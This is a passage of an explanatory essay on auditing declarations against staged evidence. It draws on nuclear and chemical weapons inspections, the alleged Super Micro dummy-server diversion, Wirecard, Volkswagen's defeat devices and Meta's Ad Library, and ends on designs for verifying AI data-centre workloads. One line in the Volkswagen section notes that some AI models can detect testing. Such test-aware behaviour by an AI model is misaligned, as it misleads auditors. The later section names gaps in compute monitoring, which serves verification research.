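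The researchers' method of detecting the changes may carry over better. In each case they had a second source of evidence, such as satellite readings or records of patients' deaths, which the audited organisation had not prepared for the audit. An auditor who may be shown decoys needs that kind of evidence about the activity itself, because checking the same decoy again would only repeat the mistake.

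## Declared inventories in weapons inspections

Weapons inspectors have spent decades checking governments with strong reasons to cheat. Almost every country without nuclear weapons has promised, under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, not to acquire any, and lets the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) check that its nuclear material stays in peaceful use. These checks, called safeguards, start from a declared inventory. The state tells the agency how much uranium and plutonium it has, where it keeps them and how its nuclear facilities are designed.

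### Counting declared material

A nuclear facility keeps accounts of its material, much as a bank does for cash. The operator records what arrives and leaves, and about once a year measures everything on the site. Inspectors then look for a difference:

material unaccounted for = opening stock + arrivals − departures − closing stock

Inspectors count the containers, weigh some of them, hold radiation detectors against others and send small samples to a laboratory. They also seal containers that should stay shut and put up cameras where nothing should move. According to NTI, an American nuclear security nonprofit, inspectors return regularly to check the seals and collect the recordings, and some equipment sends them data remotely. As long as the seals and recordings are intact, inspectors can rely on their last measurement. They call this unbroken record continuity of knowledge.

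The number of containers inspectors check depends on how much material a bomb needs. The IAEA uses a figure of 8 kilograms of plutonium, or 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium. Suppose a store holds 200 cans with a kilogram of plutonium in each. If the state emptied eight of them, a random check of 50 would have about a 90% chance of including at least one empty can. The state could instead take 40 grams from every can. Inspectors could then detect the theft by checking any can, but only with an instrument precise enough to measure a 4% shortfall. To catch both methods, inspectors take rough measurements of many cans and precise measurements of a few.

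Measurement error limits what this accounting can prove. At a plant that processes 8 tonnes of plutonium a year, a 1% error is 80 kilograms, enough for ten bombs. Seals and cameras partly make up for this because they can show that nobody removed anything.

All of these methods test the correctness of a declaration, not its completeness. Until 1991 the IAEA seldom looked for undeclared material.

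### Iraq, North Korea and South Africa

Iraq had declared a research centre at Tuwaitha, near Baghdad, along with its reactors and their fuel. Inspectors came about twice a year and found the declared material in place. After the 1991 Gulf War, the UN Security Council ordered Iraq to disclose its weapons programmes and gave inspectors much wider powers. Iraq did not mention uranium enrichment, the process that raises the share of uranium-235 until the material can fuel a reactor or a bomb, in its first declaration. But an Iraqi defector had described large magnetic enrichment machines called calutrons, and satellite images showed crews moving heavy equipment. In June 1991 inspectors caught up with a convoy near Fallujah and photographed calutron parts on the trucks while guards fired over their heads. Iraq admitted the enrichment programme days later.

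Iraq's main enrichment plants were at sites it had never declared. Its declaration was also incomplete for Tuwaitha, a site that inspectors visited. Some of the research had taken place there, close to the buildings they inspected, and Iraq had secretly used an inspected reactor to make a few grams of plutonium. In 1995 Iraq disclosed that, after invading Kuwait in August 1990, it had begun a plan to turn its declared and inspected reactor fuel into a single bomb within months. Inspectors visited only twice a year, so they might have noticed too late.

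North Korea gave the IAEA its first declaration in May 1992, saying it had separated plutonium from used reactor fuel only once, in 1990, and had obtained about 90 grams. Inspectors sampled the plutonium and the waste, and wiped the equipment for traces.

A laboratory can work out when someone separated plutonium. One isotope, plutonium-241, turns into americium-241 with a half-life of about 14.3 years, and separation removes the americium that has built up. After t years, the ratio of new americium atoms to remaining plutonium-241 atoms is 2^(t/14.3) − 1, or about 0.05 after one year, 0.10 after two and 0.16 after three. The samples indicated separations in 1989, 1990 and 1991, and the plutonium in the waste did not match the plutonium North Korea had declared.

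American satellite photographs then showed what looked like two undeclared waste stores that North Korea had tried to disguise. The IAEA asked to inspect them in February 1993. North Korea refused, and in March it announced that it would leave the treaty.

In North Korea, samples from a declared site exposed a false declaration, apparently because the government didn't realise how much a laboratory could learn from them. The samples could not show how much plutonium was missing. The reactor's fuel rods might have, since measurements of a used rod indicate how long it has been in the reactor. But in 1994 North Korea unloaded about 8,000 rods without letting inspectors set aside the ones they had selected. It also mixed the rods so that nobody could tell where each had been in the reactor, and without that information a sample of them was no longer informative.

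South Africa joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1991 and declared a large stock of highly enriched uranium. It had built six nuclear bombs and taken them apart before joining, but did not say so until March 1993. It included the uranium from the bombs in its declaration, but did not have to explain what the material had been for. The IAEA had to judge whether the declared stock was all that South Africa had ever produced.

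Inspectors worked through more than a decade of operating records from the enrichment plant. All the uranium-235 entering such a plant must end up in the product, the waste or the equipment. Suppose the plant has processed 100 tonnes of natural uranium, which contain about 711 kilograms of uranium-235, and the waste contains 411 kilograms. If little remains in the equipment, about 300 kilograms must have gone into the product. If the state declares only 250, the missing 50 would be enough for two bombs. A 5% error in measuring the waste could explain about 20 kilograms of the gap.

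South Africa's real accounts also showed an apparent gap, which took a lot of work to resolve. The IAEA eventually concluded that the declared stock was consistent with what the plant could have produced, and that it had found no sign that the inventory was incomplete. That conclusion is weaker than a finding that the inventory was complete, but the evidence for it was good. The operators had written the records to run the plant, years before anyone planned an inspection, and inspectors could check them against tonnes of waste. The government also offered access well beyond its formal obligations. Inspectors had less evidence about the bomb programme itself, because South Africa had destroyed many of the documents.

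### What the Additional Protocol added

The IAEA responded to these cases with Programme 93+2, a plan begun in 1993 to strengthen safeguards within two years. In 1995 its governing board reaffirmed that inspectors should verify that declarations are both correct and complete, according to a timeline by the US Department of Energy (2021). In 1997 the agency adopted a model Additional Protocol, which a state can add to its existing agreement. The Arms Control Association describes this as a move from accounting for known quantities to building a comprehensive picture of a state's nuclear activities.

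Under the protocol, states declare their nuclear material as well as uranium mines, workshops that make parts for enrichment centrifuges, related research, and trade in specialised equipment. A secret programme needs many of these things, so a state hiding such a programme has to keep several declarations consistent with each other. Inspectors can also compare one country's reported imports with another's reported exports.

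Inspectors can ask to visit places with no declared nuclear material, usually at 24 hours' notice, or two hours if they are already on the site. The Arms Control Association calls this the authority to visit any facility, declared or not, to resolve questions about a declaration. But the state can cover sensitive equipment, and if it can't provide access to an undeclared location, it may try to answer the agency's question another way.

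At these places, inspectors can wipe surfaces with a cotton cloth and send it to a laboratory, which looks for particles of uranium or plutonium as small as a thousandth of a millimetre. Such dust is hard to remove completely. In 2003, before Iran had applied the protocol, it let inspectors take samples at a Tehran workshop called Kalaye Electric, but only after extensive renovation. They still found highly enriched uranium, and Iran admitted that it had tested centrifuges there. Later evidence tended to support Iran's claim that much of the highly enriched dust had arrived on second-hand parts from abroad. The particles showed that Iran's declaration was incomplete, but inspectors could not reliably infer from them what it had left out.

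The IAEA also draws on satellite images, scientific papers, trade records and intelligence from other governments. Intelligence can point inspectors to a site they would never have found, as it did in Iraq. But the government that supplies it chooses what to pass on, so the agency has to guard against cherry-picking by that government as well as by the one under inspection.

The protocol's biggest weakness is that states don't have to accept it. Iran signed one in 2003 but never brought it into force. It had been applying the protocol voluntarily, but stopped in February 2021. In a report on Iran, *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026), the IAEA's head writes that without the protocol, the agency can't give credible assurance that the country has no undeclared nuclear material.

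### Syria's changing declaration

The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) checks declarations under the treaty that bans those weapons. Syria joined the treaty in 2013, weeks after rockets filled with the nerve agent sarin killed hundreds of people in Ghouta, near Damascus. It declared about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals, which international teams shipped out by mid-2014 and contractors finished destroying by early 2016. The OPCW had good evidence of what happened to the declared stock, but it lacked good evidence that Syria had declared everything.

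In 2014 the OPCW set up a Declaration Assessment Team to look for omissions in Syria's declaration. The team interviewed officials, compared documents and took samples, some of which contained traces of chemicals that Syria had not declared. Syria kept offering new explanations and had amended its declaration at least 17 times by 2021. That year it refused a visa to one of the team's experts, which stalled the team's visits. By the time the government fell in December 2024, the team had raised 26 issues and resolved only seven.

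An amendment can be a sign of honesty, since any large inventory contains mistakes. An amendment that follows an awkward laboratory result is less reassuring, because the audited party may be admitting only what the auditor can already prove. Strong evidence also came from outside the declaration. In April 2017 sarin killed dozens of people in Khan Shaykhun. Investigators from the UN and the OPCW held the Syrian government responsible, partly because the sarin's chemical make-up matched the stock Syria had declared.

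Syria's new government has since let inspectors search for what its predecessor hid. A team that went to Syria in May 2026 found undeclared chemical munitions, related materials and extensive documentation, according to UN News' *Undeclared chemical weapons found in Syria* (2026). Some of the munitions were rockets of the type used at Ghouta. Arab News' *What the discovery of Assad-era chemical weapons means for Syria* (2026) credits the find jointly to the OPCW and the Syrian authorities. In July the OPCW restored Syria's voting rights, according to Euronews' *Global chemical weapons watchdog reinstates Syria’s voting rights* (2026).

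In August the OPCW verified that Syria had destroyed 42 previously undeclared aerial bombs, its director-general said in Asharq Al-Awsat's *OPCW Praises Damascus Authorities for Addressing Legacy of Assad-Era Chemical Weapons* (2026). Al-Monitor's *Syria destroys 42 bombs in chemical stockpile purge* (2026) describes this as the first such work in the country since 2014. Shatta's report for the Syrian state news agency, *La Syrie démantèle l’héritage des armes chimiques* (2026), says Syria announced on 26 November that it had destroyed a first chemical missile, also under OPCW verification.

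These finds confirm that the assessment team was right to doubt Syria's declaration. They also show how much the team's work had depended on the old government. The team had more than ten years to examine the declaration, but the rockets were found only after the people hiding them had lost power.

The new inventory could still be incomplete. Syria has given the OPCW about 100,000 documents on the old programme, as the state agency also reported (Jeles, 2026, *Syria submits 100,000 documents on deposed regime's chemical program*). The new government chose what to hand over, just as the old one did. It has much less reason to hide anything, but it can't supply records that the old government destroyed or reveal stores that nobody now in office knows about.

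### Iran and the broken record

Iran's case is different because inspectors once had a good record of most of the material that now worries them. Iran has declared 22 nuclear facilities and one smaller location. The IAEA estimates that on 13 June 2025, when Israel began bombing some of these sites, Iran held 9,875 kilograms of enriched uranium. This included 440.9 kilograms enriched up to 60% uranium-235, of which inspectors had verified 432.9 kilograms. Weapons typically use uranium enriched to about 90%, and enriching it from 60% to that level takes relatively little extra work.

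The IAEA withdrew its inspectors that month and has not been back to the bombed sites. By June 2026 it could no longer state the stockpile's size, composition or location. Inspectors should normally verify such material every month, according to Associated Press' *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed* (2026). Murphy's *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume* (Reuters, 2026) reports that four Western governments complained in November that the agency had lacked continuity of knowledge for a year and a half.

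The IAEA has had no access since February 2021 to the workshops where Iran makes and assembles centrifuges, so it doesn't know how many there are. If Iran moved some of its uranium to a secret site, it might also have centrifuges there that inspectors have never counted.

Inspectors returned for a while, and in November 2025 the IAEA (2025) reported inspections at many of the facilities that the attacks had not damaged. The United States and Israel attacked again on 28 February 2026, and from then until November the agency inspected only the Bushehr power station. Whatever its motives, Iran selected this sample. The Bushehr reactor runs on Russian fuel enriched to 4.5%, so a clean result there is almost no evidence about the 60% uranium.

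Iran added a new enrichment plant at Isfahan to its declared inventory on 12 June 2025. The IAEA planned to visit the next day, but the bombing started that day. Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026) reports that the agency still does not know the plant's exact location or whether it contains nuclear material. Diplomats believe the plant is in a network of tunnels. Modified Code 3.1 requires states to report a new facility as soon as they decide to build it, but Iran stopped applying that rule in 2021.

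Satellite images have provided very little of the missing information. In February 2026 the IAEA saw regular vehicle traffic at the entrance to the Isfahan tunnels where Iran had stored some of its most highly enriched uranium. The images gave the agency a reason to ask for access, but did not show what the vehicles were carrying.

Renewed access would not fully restore the record. Suppose inspectors returned and found 400 of the 440.9 kilograms. The missing 40.9 kilograms, if enriched to 60%, would contain about 25 kilograms of uranium-235, roughly enough for one bomb. The bombing might have scattered the material, or Iran might have removed it. Inspectors could measure what was left and search the rubble for traces, but they would have no recordings from the months when the material disappeared.

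Iran says it can't resume talks on monitoring while the United States threatens its nuclear sites. It has also told the IAEA that it fears someone will misuse information about its programme. *Iran's Nuclear Standoff* (Rahman, 2026) reports that on 29 November Iran's nuclear chief, Mohammad Eslami, repeated that inspectors could not return until the agency condemned the attacks, and that he called the ban a wartime security measure unrelated to secrecy. Western governments call this "stonewalling" and say that inspectors have long been ready to return.

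A state with nothing to hide might also refuse to let anyone map sites that its enemies had just bombed, so Iran's refusal alone is fairly weak evidence of cheating. The case against Iran does not rest on the refusal, because on 12 June 2025, the day before the bombing began, the IAEA's board found Iran in breach of its obligations for failing to cooperate over undeclared material at several places.

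### Violations that nobody found

These cases can't be used to estimate how often inspections catch cheating. Iraq's programme came to light after the country lost a war, South Africa revealed its own bombs, and Syria's hidden rockets emerged after a revolution. North Korea is the clearest case of inspectors' own measurements exposing a false declaration. States that hid a programme successfully do not appear in the record, so if inspectors know of five violations, there may have been six or fifty. The record also does not show how many governments decided not to cheat because they expected inspectors to notice.

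Iraq also shows the opposite mistake of treating missing records as evidence of hidden weapons. In 1991 it secretly destroyed many of its chemical and biological weapons, and it could not later fully document the destruction. Inspectors spent years trying to account for the missing weapons, and the American and British governments treated the gaps as signs of a hidden arsenal. After they invaded in 2003, an American-led search found no stockpiles. The NoCherry protocol fails an audited party for any item it can't produce, which is reasonable when a company is trying to certify a set of test questions but much more dangerous when the penalty is an invasion.

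### Access that exposes secrets

Iraq had some reason to be wary of inspectors. In 1999, a few weeks after the United States and Britain bombed Iraqi military and security sites, American officials acknowledged that intelligence agents had worked on UN inspection teams in Iraq. This makes Iran's fear harder to dismiss, though it doesn't show that anyone used IAEA data to plan the later attacks on Iran.

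The political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman argue that arms control is so rare because of the trade-off between transparency and security. In a war, a rival could exploit what it learned from inspections. If no level of access is both informative enough for one side and safe enough for the other, the two sides will not reach an agreement, even if both would prefer to stop building weapons.

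Better methods can sometimes create such a level. The warhead protocol that compares objects without revealing their design is one attempt. Harack and colleagues say new ways of verifying missiles helped make possible the 1987 treaty in which the United States and the Soviet Union gave up their intermediate-range missiles.

States often have to accept some uncertainty, and they may disagree about how much. *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) describes the talks in early 1963 on banning all nuclear tests. Seismographs could not always tell an underground explosion from an earthquake, so the United States wanted seven inspections a year on Soviet territory. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, offered three. If there were 50 ambiguous tremors a year and one was a bomb, three random inspections would have a 6% chance of finding it, and seven would have a 14% chance. Other evidence would have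 helped inspectors choose which tremors to investigate, but calculation alone could not have produced either number. Daley describes both as political judgements about how much uncertainty a government should accept. The treaty the two sides signed later that year did not ban underground tests, the kind that needed inspections.

Daley expects the same trade-off in any agreement between the United States and China to declare large AI training runs, with an added difficulty. Better tools for analysing a data centre's records would catch more violations, but they would also reveal more about how its owner trains models. If the two sides restricted the records to prevent this, domestic opponents could cite the remaining uncertainty to demand more access.

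Daley also doubts that the basis for some Cold War treaties would apply to AI. Those treaties depended partly on each side accepting that the other was about as strong and could destroy it. A country that expected its lead in AI to become permanent would have little reason to accept monitoring, however well it protected the country's secrets.

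## Staged stock and altered tests in companies

In August 2025 the compliance team of an American server manufacturer audited a customer's stock of AI servers at a rented warehouse in Southeast Asia. Prosecutors say the real servers had already gone to China, which American export rules forbid without a licence. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Three Charged With Conspiring To Unlawfully Divert U.S. Artificial Intelligence Technology* (2026), the conspirators had replaced them with "thousands" of dummies, which were non-working copies. The team counted 2,107 servers, according to EconoTimes' *Five U.S. Cases Trace Alleged Routes for Nvidia Equipment to China* (2026).

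In March 2026 prosecutors charged Yih-Shyan Liaw, a co-founder of the manufacturer, Super Micro Computer, along with a Taiwan manager, Ruei-Tsang Chang, and a broker, Ting-Wei Sun. Prosecutors allege that the Southeast Asian customer bought about $2.5 billion worth of servers in 2024 and 2025 while acting as a front for buyers in China. Super Micro is not a defendant. It says the alleged conduct broke company rules and that the people involved deceived it.

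Only Sun has admitted guilt. He entered his plea on Thursday 8 October 2026, according to the court docket cited in Freifeld's Reuters report, *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers* (2026). EconoTimes dates the written plea agreement to 12 November. AsiaOne's *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers* (2026) reports that Sun pleaded guilty to four counts, including conspiracies to break export controls, smuggle goods, defraud the United States and obstruct justice. His plea does not prove every detail in the indictment, or anything about the other defendants.

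Liaw pleaded not guilty on 1 April (Bloomberg Law, *Super Micro Co-Founder Pleads Not Guilty in China Smuggling Case*, 2026) and is awaiting trial. Chang is still at large. On 8 December prosecutors added another defendant, Shuwei Shao, whom they accuse of using companies as fronts for the orders. They describe Shao as a fugitive (AFP, *US indicts three on smuggling Nvidia chips to China*, 2026).

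Super Micro's compliance team noticed the customer's growing orders, put some shipments on hold and started audits. Prosecutors say that Liaw and Chang worked to lift the holds, and that before any servers were counted, Chang arranged for a "friendly" auditor and helped produce false leases. The leases suggested that the customer had enough data-centre space for its purchases, according to *How prosecutors allege Supermicro-linked employees and associates diverted AI servers to China* (2026). KEYT reported that, according to prosecutors, one auditor was away enjoying entertainment paid for by the customer, and Sun sent this auditor photographs and videos of the staged servers.

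If that is true, the audited party chose the auditor, paid for the auditor's entertainment and supplied the pictures. Super Micro's own sales executives were also working against its compliance team, so the team could not trust everyone at the company.

Prosecutors say that some of the same dummies reappeared when the US Department of Commerce inspected the customer's stock in December 2025. Surveillance cameras recorded people preparing the dummies, and prosecutors have released images from the footage. The footage was not made to satisfy an auditor, unlike the photographs that Sun allegedly sent.

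### Telling a dummy from a working server

A larger sample would not have helped much. If only half of the 2,107 units were dummies, a random sample of ten would have included at least one about 99.9% of the time. But an inspector who read only the labels on the boxes could have checked all 2,107 and learned almost nothing about what was inside.

An inspector could counter this by picking a few boxes at random, having them opened on the spot, and powering on the servers, which would expose any non-working replicas. The inspector could then run a short calculation that needs the expensive chips, read the serial numbers stored in the electronics, and compare them with the manufacturer's shipping records. Recent Nvidia data-centre chips also hold a secret key that the manufacturer can vouch for. Unlike a sticker, such a chip can prove its identity by signing a random number that the inspector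 has just chosen.

The customer could keep a few real servers and move them to whichever warehouse the inspector was visiting. To prevent this, the inspector should choose the boxes personally, seal each machine after testing it, and visit all the warehouses on the same day.

An auditor can make some checks without opening a box. An AI server with eight high-end chips can draw about 10 kilowatts, so 2,107 of them running at full load would need about 21 megawatts, before cooling. An electricity company could say whether a site had ever used close to that much. If the customer said that the servers were still in their boxes, the auditor should have asked why anyone would buy expensive machines that lose value quickly and leave them in a warehouse. The owner of the data centre named in a lease could also say whether the lease was real, provided that the auditor found the owner independently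 and not through a telephone number supplied by the customer.

### McKesson & Robbins

Financial auditors have known about imaginary stock since at least 1938, when a scandal broke at McKesson & Robbins, a large American drug company. Its president, F. Donald Coster, was really Philip Musica, a convicted swindler. He and his brothers, who also used false names, had invented a trade in raw drugs supposedly stored in Canada, with forged paperwork including orders, invoices and shipping notices.

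The company's accounts for 1937 showed assets of more than $87 million. About $19 million of this did not exist, including $10 million of stock and $9 million that customers supposedly owed. The auditors, Price Waterhouse, had compared the accounts with the company's documents, which agreed because the same people had written all of them. Standard practice at the time did not require auditors to inspect the stock or write to the customers. The company's treasurer, Julian Thompson, became suspicious and began his own enquiries.

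In 1939 the American accounting profession made it standard for auditors to attend a company's stock count and to ask its customers directly how much they owe. Both procedures replace the company's own documents with evidence that is harder for it to control. Attending the count lets auditors see whether the stock exists, and customers' replies let them check the debts against another organisation's records. A convincing decoy can still defeat the first check, and a false customer can defeat the second. The Super Micro case allegedly involved both.

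### From the list to the floor, and from the floor to the list

An auditor can pick entries from a company's stock list and look for the goods in the warehouse, which can reveal items that don't exist or aren't where the company says they are. The auditor can also pick goods in the warehouse and look for their entries, which can reveal stock left off the list.

Suppose a company lists 1,000 servers and its warehouse contains 1,000, but 100 of the listed servers are missing and 100 unlisted ones have taken their place. A count will match the list. If the auditor picks 30 entries at random and looks for the machines, there is a 96% chance that at least one will be missing. Picking 30 machines at random and looking for their entries gives the same chance of finding at least one unlisted machine. The first test alone would never reveal the unlisted servers, however many entries the auditor checked.

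Choosing goods at random from a warehouse floor is harder than choosing entries from a list, because the goods aren't numbered in advance. An auditor can number the shelf positions on a floor plan, draw some of those numbers at random, and examine the goods at those positions. If staff lead the auditor to convenient shelves instead, the sample is cherry-picked.

A company that wants to look rich will invent stock, so its financial auditor will worry mainly about entries with no goods behind them. A company hiding forbidden activity wants to leave things out of its records instead. For the chatbot company, the important test therefore starts from the storage system and works back to the catalogue, because that is how an auditor would find a file of customer conversations that the company had never listed.

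Neither test will find unlisted servers in a building the auditor never enters. Both will also miss a dummy with a plausible serial number, since it will match its entry in both directions.

### Current American standards

The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board sets the standards for audits of companies listed in the United States. Its sampling standard, AS 2315, allows both statistical samples and samples chosen by judgement, but every item should have a chance of selection. To look for omitted items, the auditor should sample from a source that would include them. To find unrecorded debts, for example, an auditor can sample payments the company made after the end of the year and check whether it had recorded the bills those payments settled.

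Auditors may also pick particular items because they are large or look suspicious. This is often sensible, but under the board's rules on evidence they can't project the results onto the items they didn't examine.

AS 2510 normally requires the auditor to attend the stock count and to make or observe some of the counts. When an outside warehouse holds the goods, the auditor should ask the warehouse keeper for written confirmation. If the amount is large, the auditor must also take a further step, such as attending a count there or testing how the company vetted the keeper.

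The board's standard on fraud, AS 2401, comes closest to addressing dummy servers. It suggests arriving at a warehouse unannounced, examining the contents of boxed goods more closely, and checking whether stacks of goods are hollow. It also suggests using a specialist where the auditor might not recognise the genuine product, as an accountant may need an engineer to identify what is inside a server.

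These standards did not govern Super Micro's visit, which was a check on export compliance. Once Super Micro had sold the servers, they were no longer part of its stock, so its financial auditor had no ordinary reason to visit them. A clean financial audit of the manufacturer would therefore provide very little evidence of where its customers had sent the machines.

The newest of the standards, AS 2310, covers confirmations and applies to financial years ending on or after 15 June 2025. The auditor must choose which balances to confirm, send the requests and receive the replies directly. For cash in a bank, the auditor must get confirmation or look directly at the bank's own information. The standard allows more exceptions for customers' debts, since customers often ignore the requests, but the auditor still needs evidence from outside the company where it is available.

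### Wirecard and the control of replies

Wirecard, a German payments company, collapsed in June 2020 after admitting that €1.9 billion, about a quarter of its balance sheet, probably did not exist. A trustee supposedly held the money in accounts at two banks in the Philippines. Both banks said that the account documents were false and that Wirecard was not a customer. The Philippine central bank said that the money had never entered the country's financial system.

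Wirecard's auditor, EY, had approved its financial statements for years. Before the bank accounts supposedly moved to the Philippines, Wirecard claimed to keep much of the money at a bank in Singapore. The *Financial Times* reported in 2020 that for three years EY had not asked that bank directly about the balances, and had relied on documents and screenshots from the trustee and Wirecard. EY has said it was the victim of an elaborate fraud designed to deceive investors and auditors. In 2023 Germany's audit regulator found that EY had breached its professional duties, fined it €500,000 and barred it for two years from taking on new audits of certain important companies.

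A confirmation is useful because it comes from someone independent of the audited company. If the reply comes through the company, or through a trustee the company appointed, the auditor may have only another company document under a bank's name. Before Wirecard failed, international standards already required auditors to control their confirmation requests and the replies. The weakness was in how Wirecard's auditor used confirmations, and a new rule alone won't prevent that.

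Even a direct reply can be false if it comes from the wrong person. After the collapse, both Philippine banks investigated junior employees whose names were connected with the false papers. An auditor should find the bank's address independently, write to a central office instead of a named contact at a branch, and check that the person who replies has the authority to do so. For a very large balance, the auditor could also choose a sum, have the company transfer it to another bank at short notice, and check that it arrives. This would show that the company could use that sum, but not that it owned the rest.

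### Cars that recognised the test

Volkswagen deceived regulators with cars that behaved differently during the test than in normal driving. The company did not need a false document or a dummy. Regulators tested real cars, and the readings were accurate.

American regulators measured exhaust gases in a laboratory, with the car on rollers following a published pattern of speeds. Volkswagen installed software that recognised these conditions and turned the pollution controls fully on, but turned them down on the road. In September 2015 the EPA accused the company of using this software in nearly half a million American diesel cars, which emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides in normal driving. Volkswagen said about 11 million cars worldwide had the software, and in 2017 it pleaded guilty to criminal charges in the United States.

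The first strong evidence against Volkswagen came from researchers at West Virginia University, who were not looking for fraud. In *In-Use Emissions Testing of Light-Duty Diesel Vehicles in the United States* (2014), Thompson, Carder, Besch and colleagues put portable measuring equipment in three diesel cars and drove them on ordinary roads. A Volkswagen Jetta emitted 15 to 35 times the American limit for nitrogen oxides, and a Volkswagen Passat 5 to 20 times. The third car, a BMW, generally stayed within the limit. Both Volkswagens had passed the standard test when the researchers ran it in a Californian regulator's laboratory.

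These measurements did not show why the cars polluted more on the road. Hills, heavy loads and cold engines can all raise emissions, and Volkswagen at first blamed technical problems and unusual driving conditions. The BMW had been driven on similar roads without the same result, which made this explanation less convincing. Volkswagen recalled cars in late 2014 and changed their software, but the Californian regulator tested them again and still found too much pollution. The regulator also varied the laboratory test, which helped to separate the effects of driving conditions and software. Volkswagen admitted the deception only after regulators refused to approve its diesel models for the next year.

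A measurement that the software did not detect as a test exposed the deception. Testing more randomly chosen cars in the laboratory would have been useless, because every car with the software would have passed. An auditor can make a test harder to detect by keeping its details secret and changing them often, but measuring the product in ordinary use is better, because there are then no special test conditions to detect. Some AI models can also detect when someone is testing them, which raises a similar problem for their auditors.

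### Meta's advertising library

Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, runs the Ad Library, a public, searchable database of advertisements on its platforms. Regulators and journalists use it to look for scams. On 31 December 2025 Reuters reported, citing internal company documents, that Meta had worked to reduce the number of scams they would find.

The effort began in Japan, where fraudulent advertisements had used the names of celebrities and Meta feared that the government would make it verify every advertiser's identity. According to Reuters, staff worked out which keywords and celebrity names people in Japan used to search the library for scams. They then ran the same searches repeatedly and deleted the fraudulent advertisements they found from both the library and the platforms. According to one document, the aim was to make such material "not findable" for regulators, investigators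 and journalists. Japan did not impose the verification rule, and Meta later used the method in other markets, including the United States, Europe and India.

Meta disputes that this was deceptive. Its spokesman, Andy Stone, told Reuters that removing scam advertisements from the library also removes them from the company's platforms, and that fewer scams in the library mean fewer scams for users to see. Stone called it disingenuous to suggest otherwise.

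Stone is right that the deleted advertisements were really gone, and people in Japan were presumably safer for it. But the deletions would still make the library a misleading sample. Suppose the platforms carry 1,000 scam advertisements and the regulator's usual searches would find 200 of them. If the company deletes those 200, it removes only 20% of the scams, but the regulator's searches will find none. The regulator might reasonably conclude that the problem was almost solved.

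This is a subtler form of cherry-picking, because Meta only had to predict the searches rather than choose them. The auditor could choose any keywords, but had to enter them into Meta's own system, which may have let Meta see what people were looking for. A regulator could instead ask for a random sample of all the advertisements Meta showed in a given week, weighted by how many people saw each one and drawn after Meta had committed to the full list. It could also recruit volunteers to record the advertisements they see. Any advertisement a volunteer saw should be on the list, so these records would help to show whether the list was complete.

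The evidence against Meta is also limited. It consists of documents that Reuters obtained, and whoever supplied them may have chosen the most damaging ones. They show what some staff intended, but not how many scams remained on the platforms after the searches stopped finding any.

### How these cases came to light

Hardly any of these deceptions were caught by the routine check they were meant to defeat. A suspicious treasurer exposed McKesson & Robbins, journalists and short sellers had questioned Wirecard for years, and university researchers tested Volkswagen's cars for other reasons. As with weapons inspections, undiscovered deceptions are missing from the record. Case reports can therefore show how an audit fails and which other evidence can reveal the failure, but not how many audits involve staged evidence.

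Estimating that number would require an event that exposed many companies to closer scrutiny, whether or not anyone suspected them. In *How Pervasive Is Corporate Fraud?* (2023), Alexander Dyck, Adair Morse and Luigi Zingales used the 2002 collapse of the audit firm Arthur Andersen to study corporate fraud in general. Andersen's clients had to find new auditors, who had every reason to examine the old accounts closely. By comparing how much fraud came to light at these companies and at others, they estimated that only about a third of frauds are normally detected, and that about 10% of large American listed companies commit securities fraud in an average year. Their figures are reliable only if Andersen's former clients were no more dishonest than other companies, and they cover many kinds of fraud that involve no decoys. Nobody has a comparable estimate for dummy stock or altered tests.

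## Checking declared work inside AI data centres

An inspector can confirm that a server is real by switching it on, but that doesn't show what the server was doing last month. Suppose an AI company declares that a known data centre spent March answering customers' questions. The auditor must check whether the machines did that work and whether they did anything else, such as training an undeclared model at night. Engineers call each of these jobs a workload.

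Baker and colleagues describe six largely independent layers of evidence about workloads. The first is security features built into AI chips. Two more use equipment attached from outside, with taps recording network traffic and sensors measuring physical quantities such as power. The other three rely on people, through methods such as whistleblower programmes and staff interviews.

### Recording first and choosing later

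Cankaya, in *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, combines several of these layers in a design for an agreement between rival states. Cankaya assumes the worst about both sides: the operator may be colluding with its government to break the rules, and the auditor may be trying to steal the operator's secrets. The design is a working draft, and nobody has built the system. It would work as follows:

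1. The auditor puts a tap on every cable that connects a group of AI servers to the outside world. Guards, sensors and inspections make sure that the servers have no other connection.
2. The tap computes hashes of all the traffic and sends only those to the auditor. A glass splitter on the cable gives the operator an identical copy, so the operator can check that nothing else is leaving.
3. The operator keeps the original data, or the means to reproduce it exactly. It also writes a manifest that lists which hashes belong to which job.
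4. Later, the auditor picks hashes at random. The operator has to load the matching data into a sealed set of computers inside the data centre.
5. The operator, the auditor and a third party have each supplied one of those computers. Each computer checks the data against the hashes, runs the job again and tests whether the rules allowed it.
6. The computers compare their verdicts. If they agree, both sides receive the same short result, which by default contains nothing more than the hashes if all is well.

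The operator has less choice here than under the NoCherry protocol, where the audited party still decides which files to commit to. The tap commits to everything that crosses the cable, so the operator can't leave out an embarrassing job or later replace its data with a decoy. The operator still writes the manifest, but the sealed computers can check it against the recorded traffic.

The auditor can also recheck old records when better software becomes available, so an operator that wants to hide something has to produce records that will pass future tests as well as current ones.

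Cankaya calculates that if 3,000 checks find no false records, an auditor can be 95% confident that no more than 0.1% of the records are false, whatever the size of the data centre. The checks would probably miss a single forbidden job among millions.

The sealed computers are the most sensitive part of the design because the auditor's machine has to process the operator's secrets. Cankaya would isolate them from every network, let the auditor's requests in through a one-way link and release nothing until the machines agree. Re-running an AI job takes fast chips that are too complicated for either side to inspect fully. A small trusted computer would therefore give the fast chip the job's inputs but withhold the answer that the operator claimed, so that a corrupt chip could not simply copy it.

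Cankaya hopes to keep the cost below 10% of the cost of the monitored hardware, and ideally below 1%. One way to save money is to leave most traffic between the chips unrecorded, because there is so much of it. The taps would then miss any job whose results never leave the group of servers. Monitoring a large training run could therefore mean drawing the boundary around the whole cluster. The design also does not cover data centres that the auditor doesn't know about.

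### Estimates for the tap

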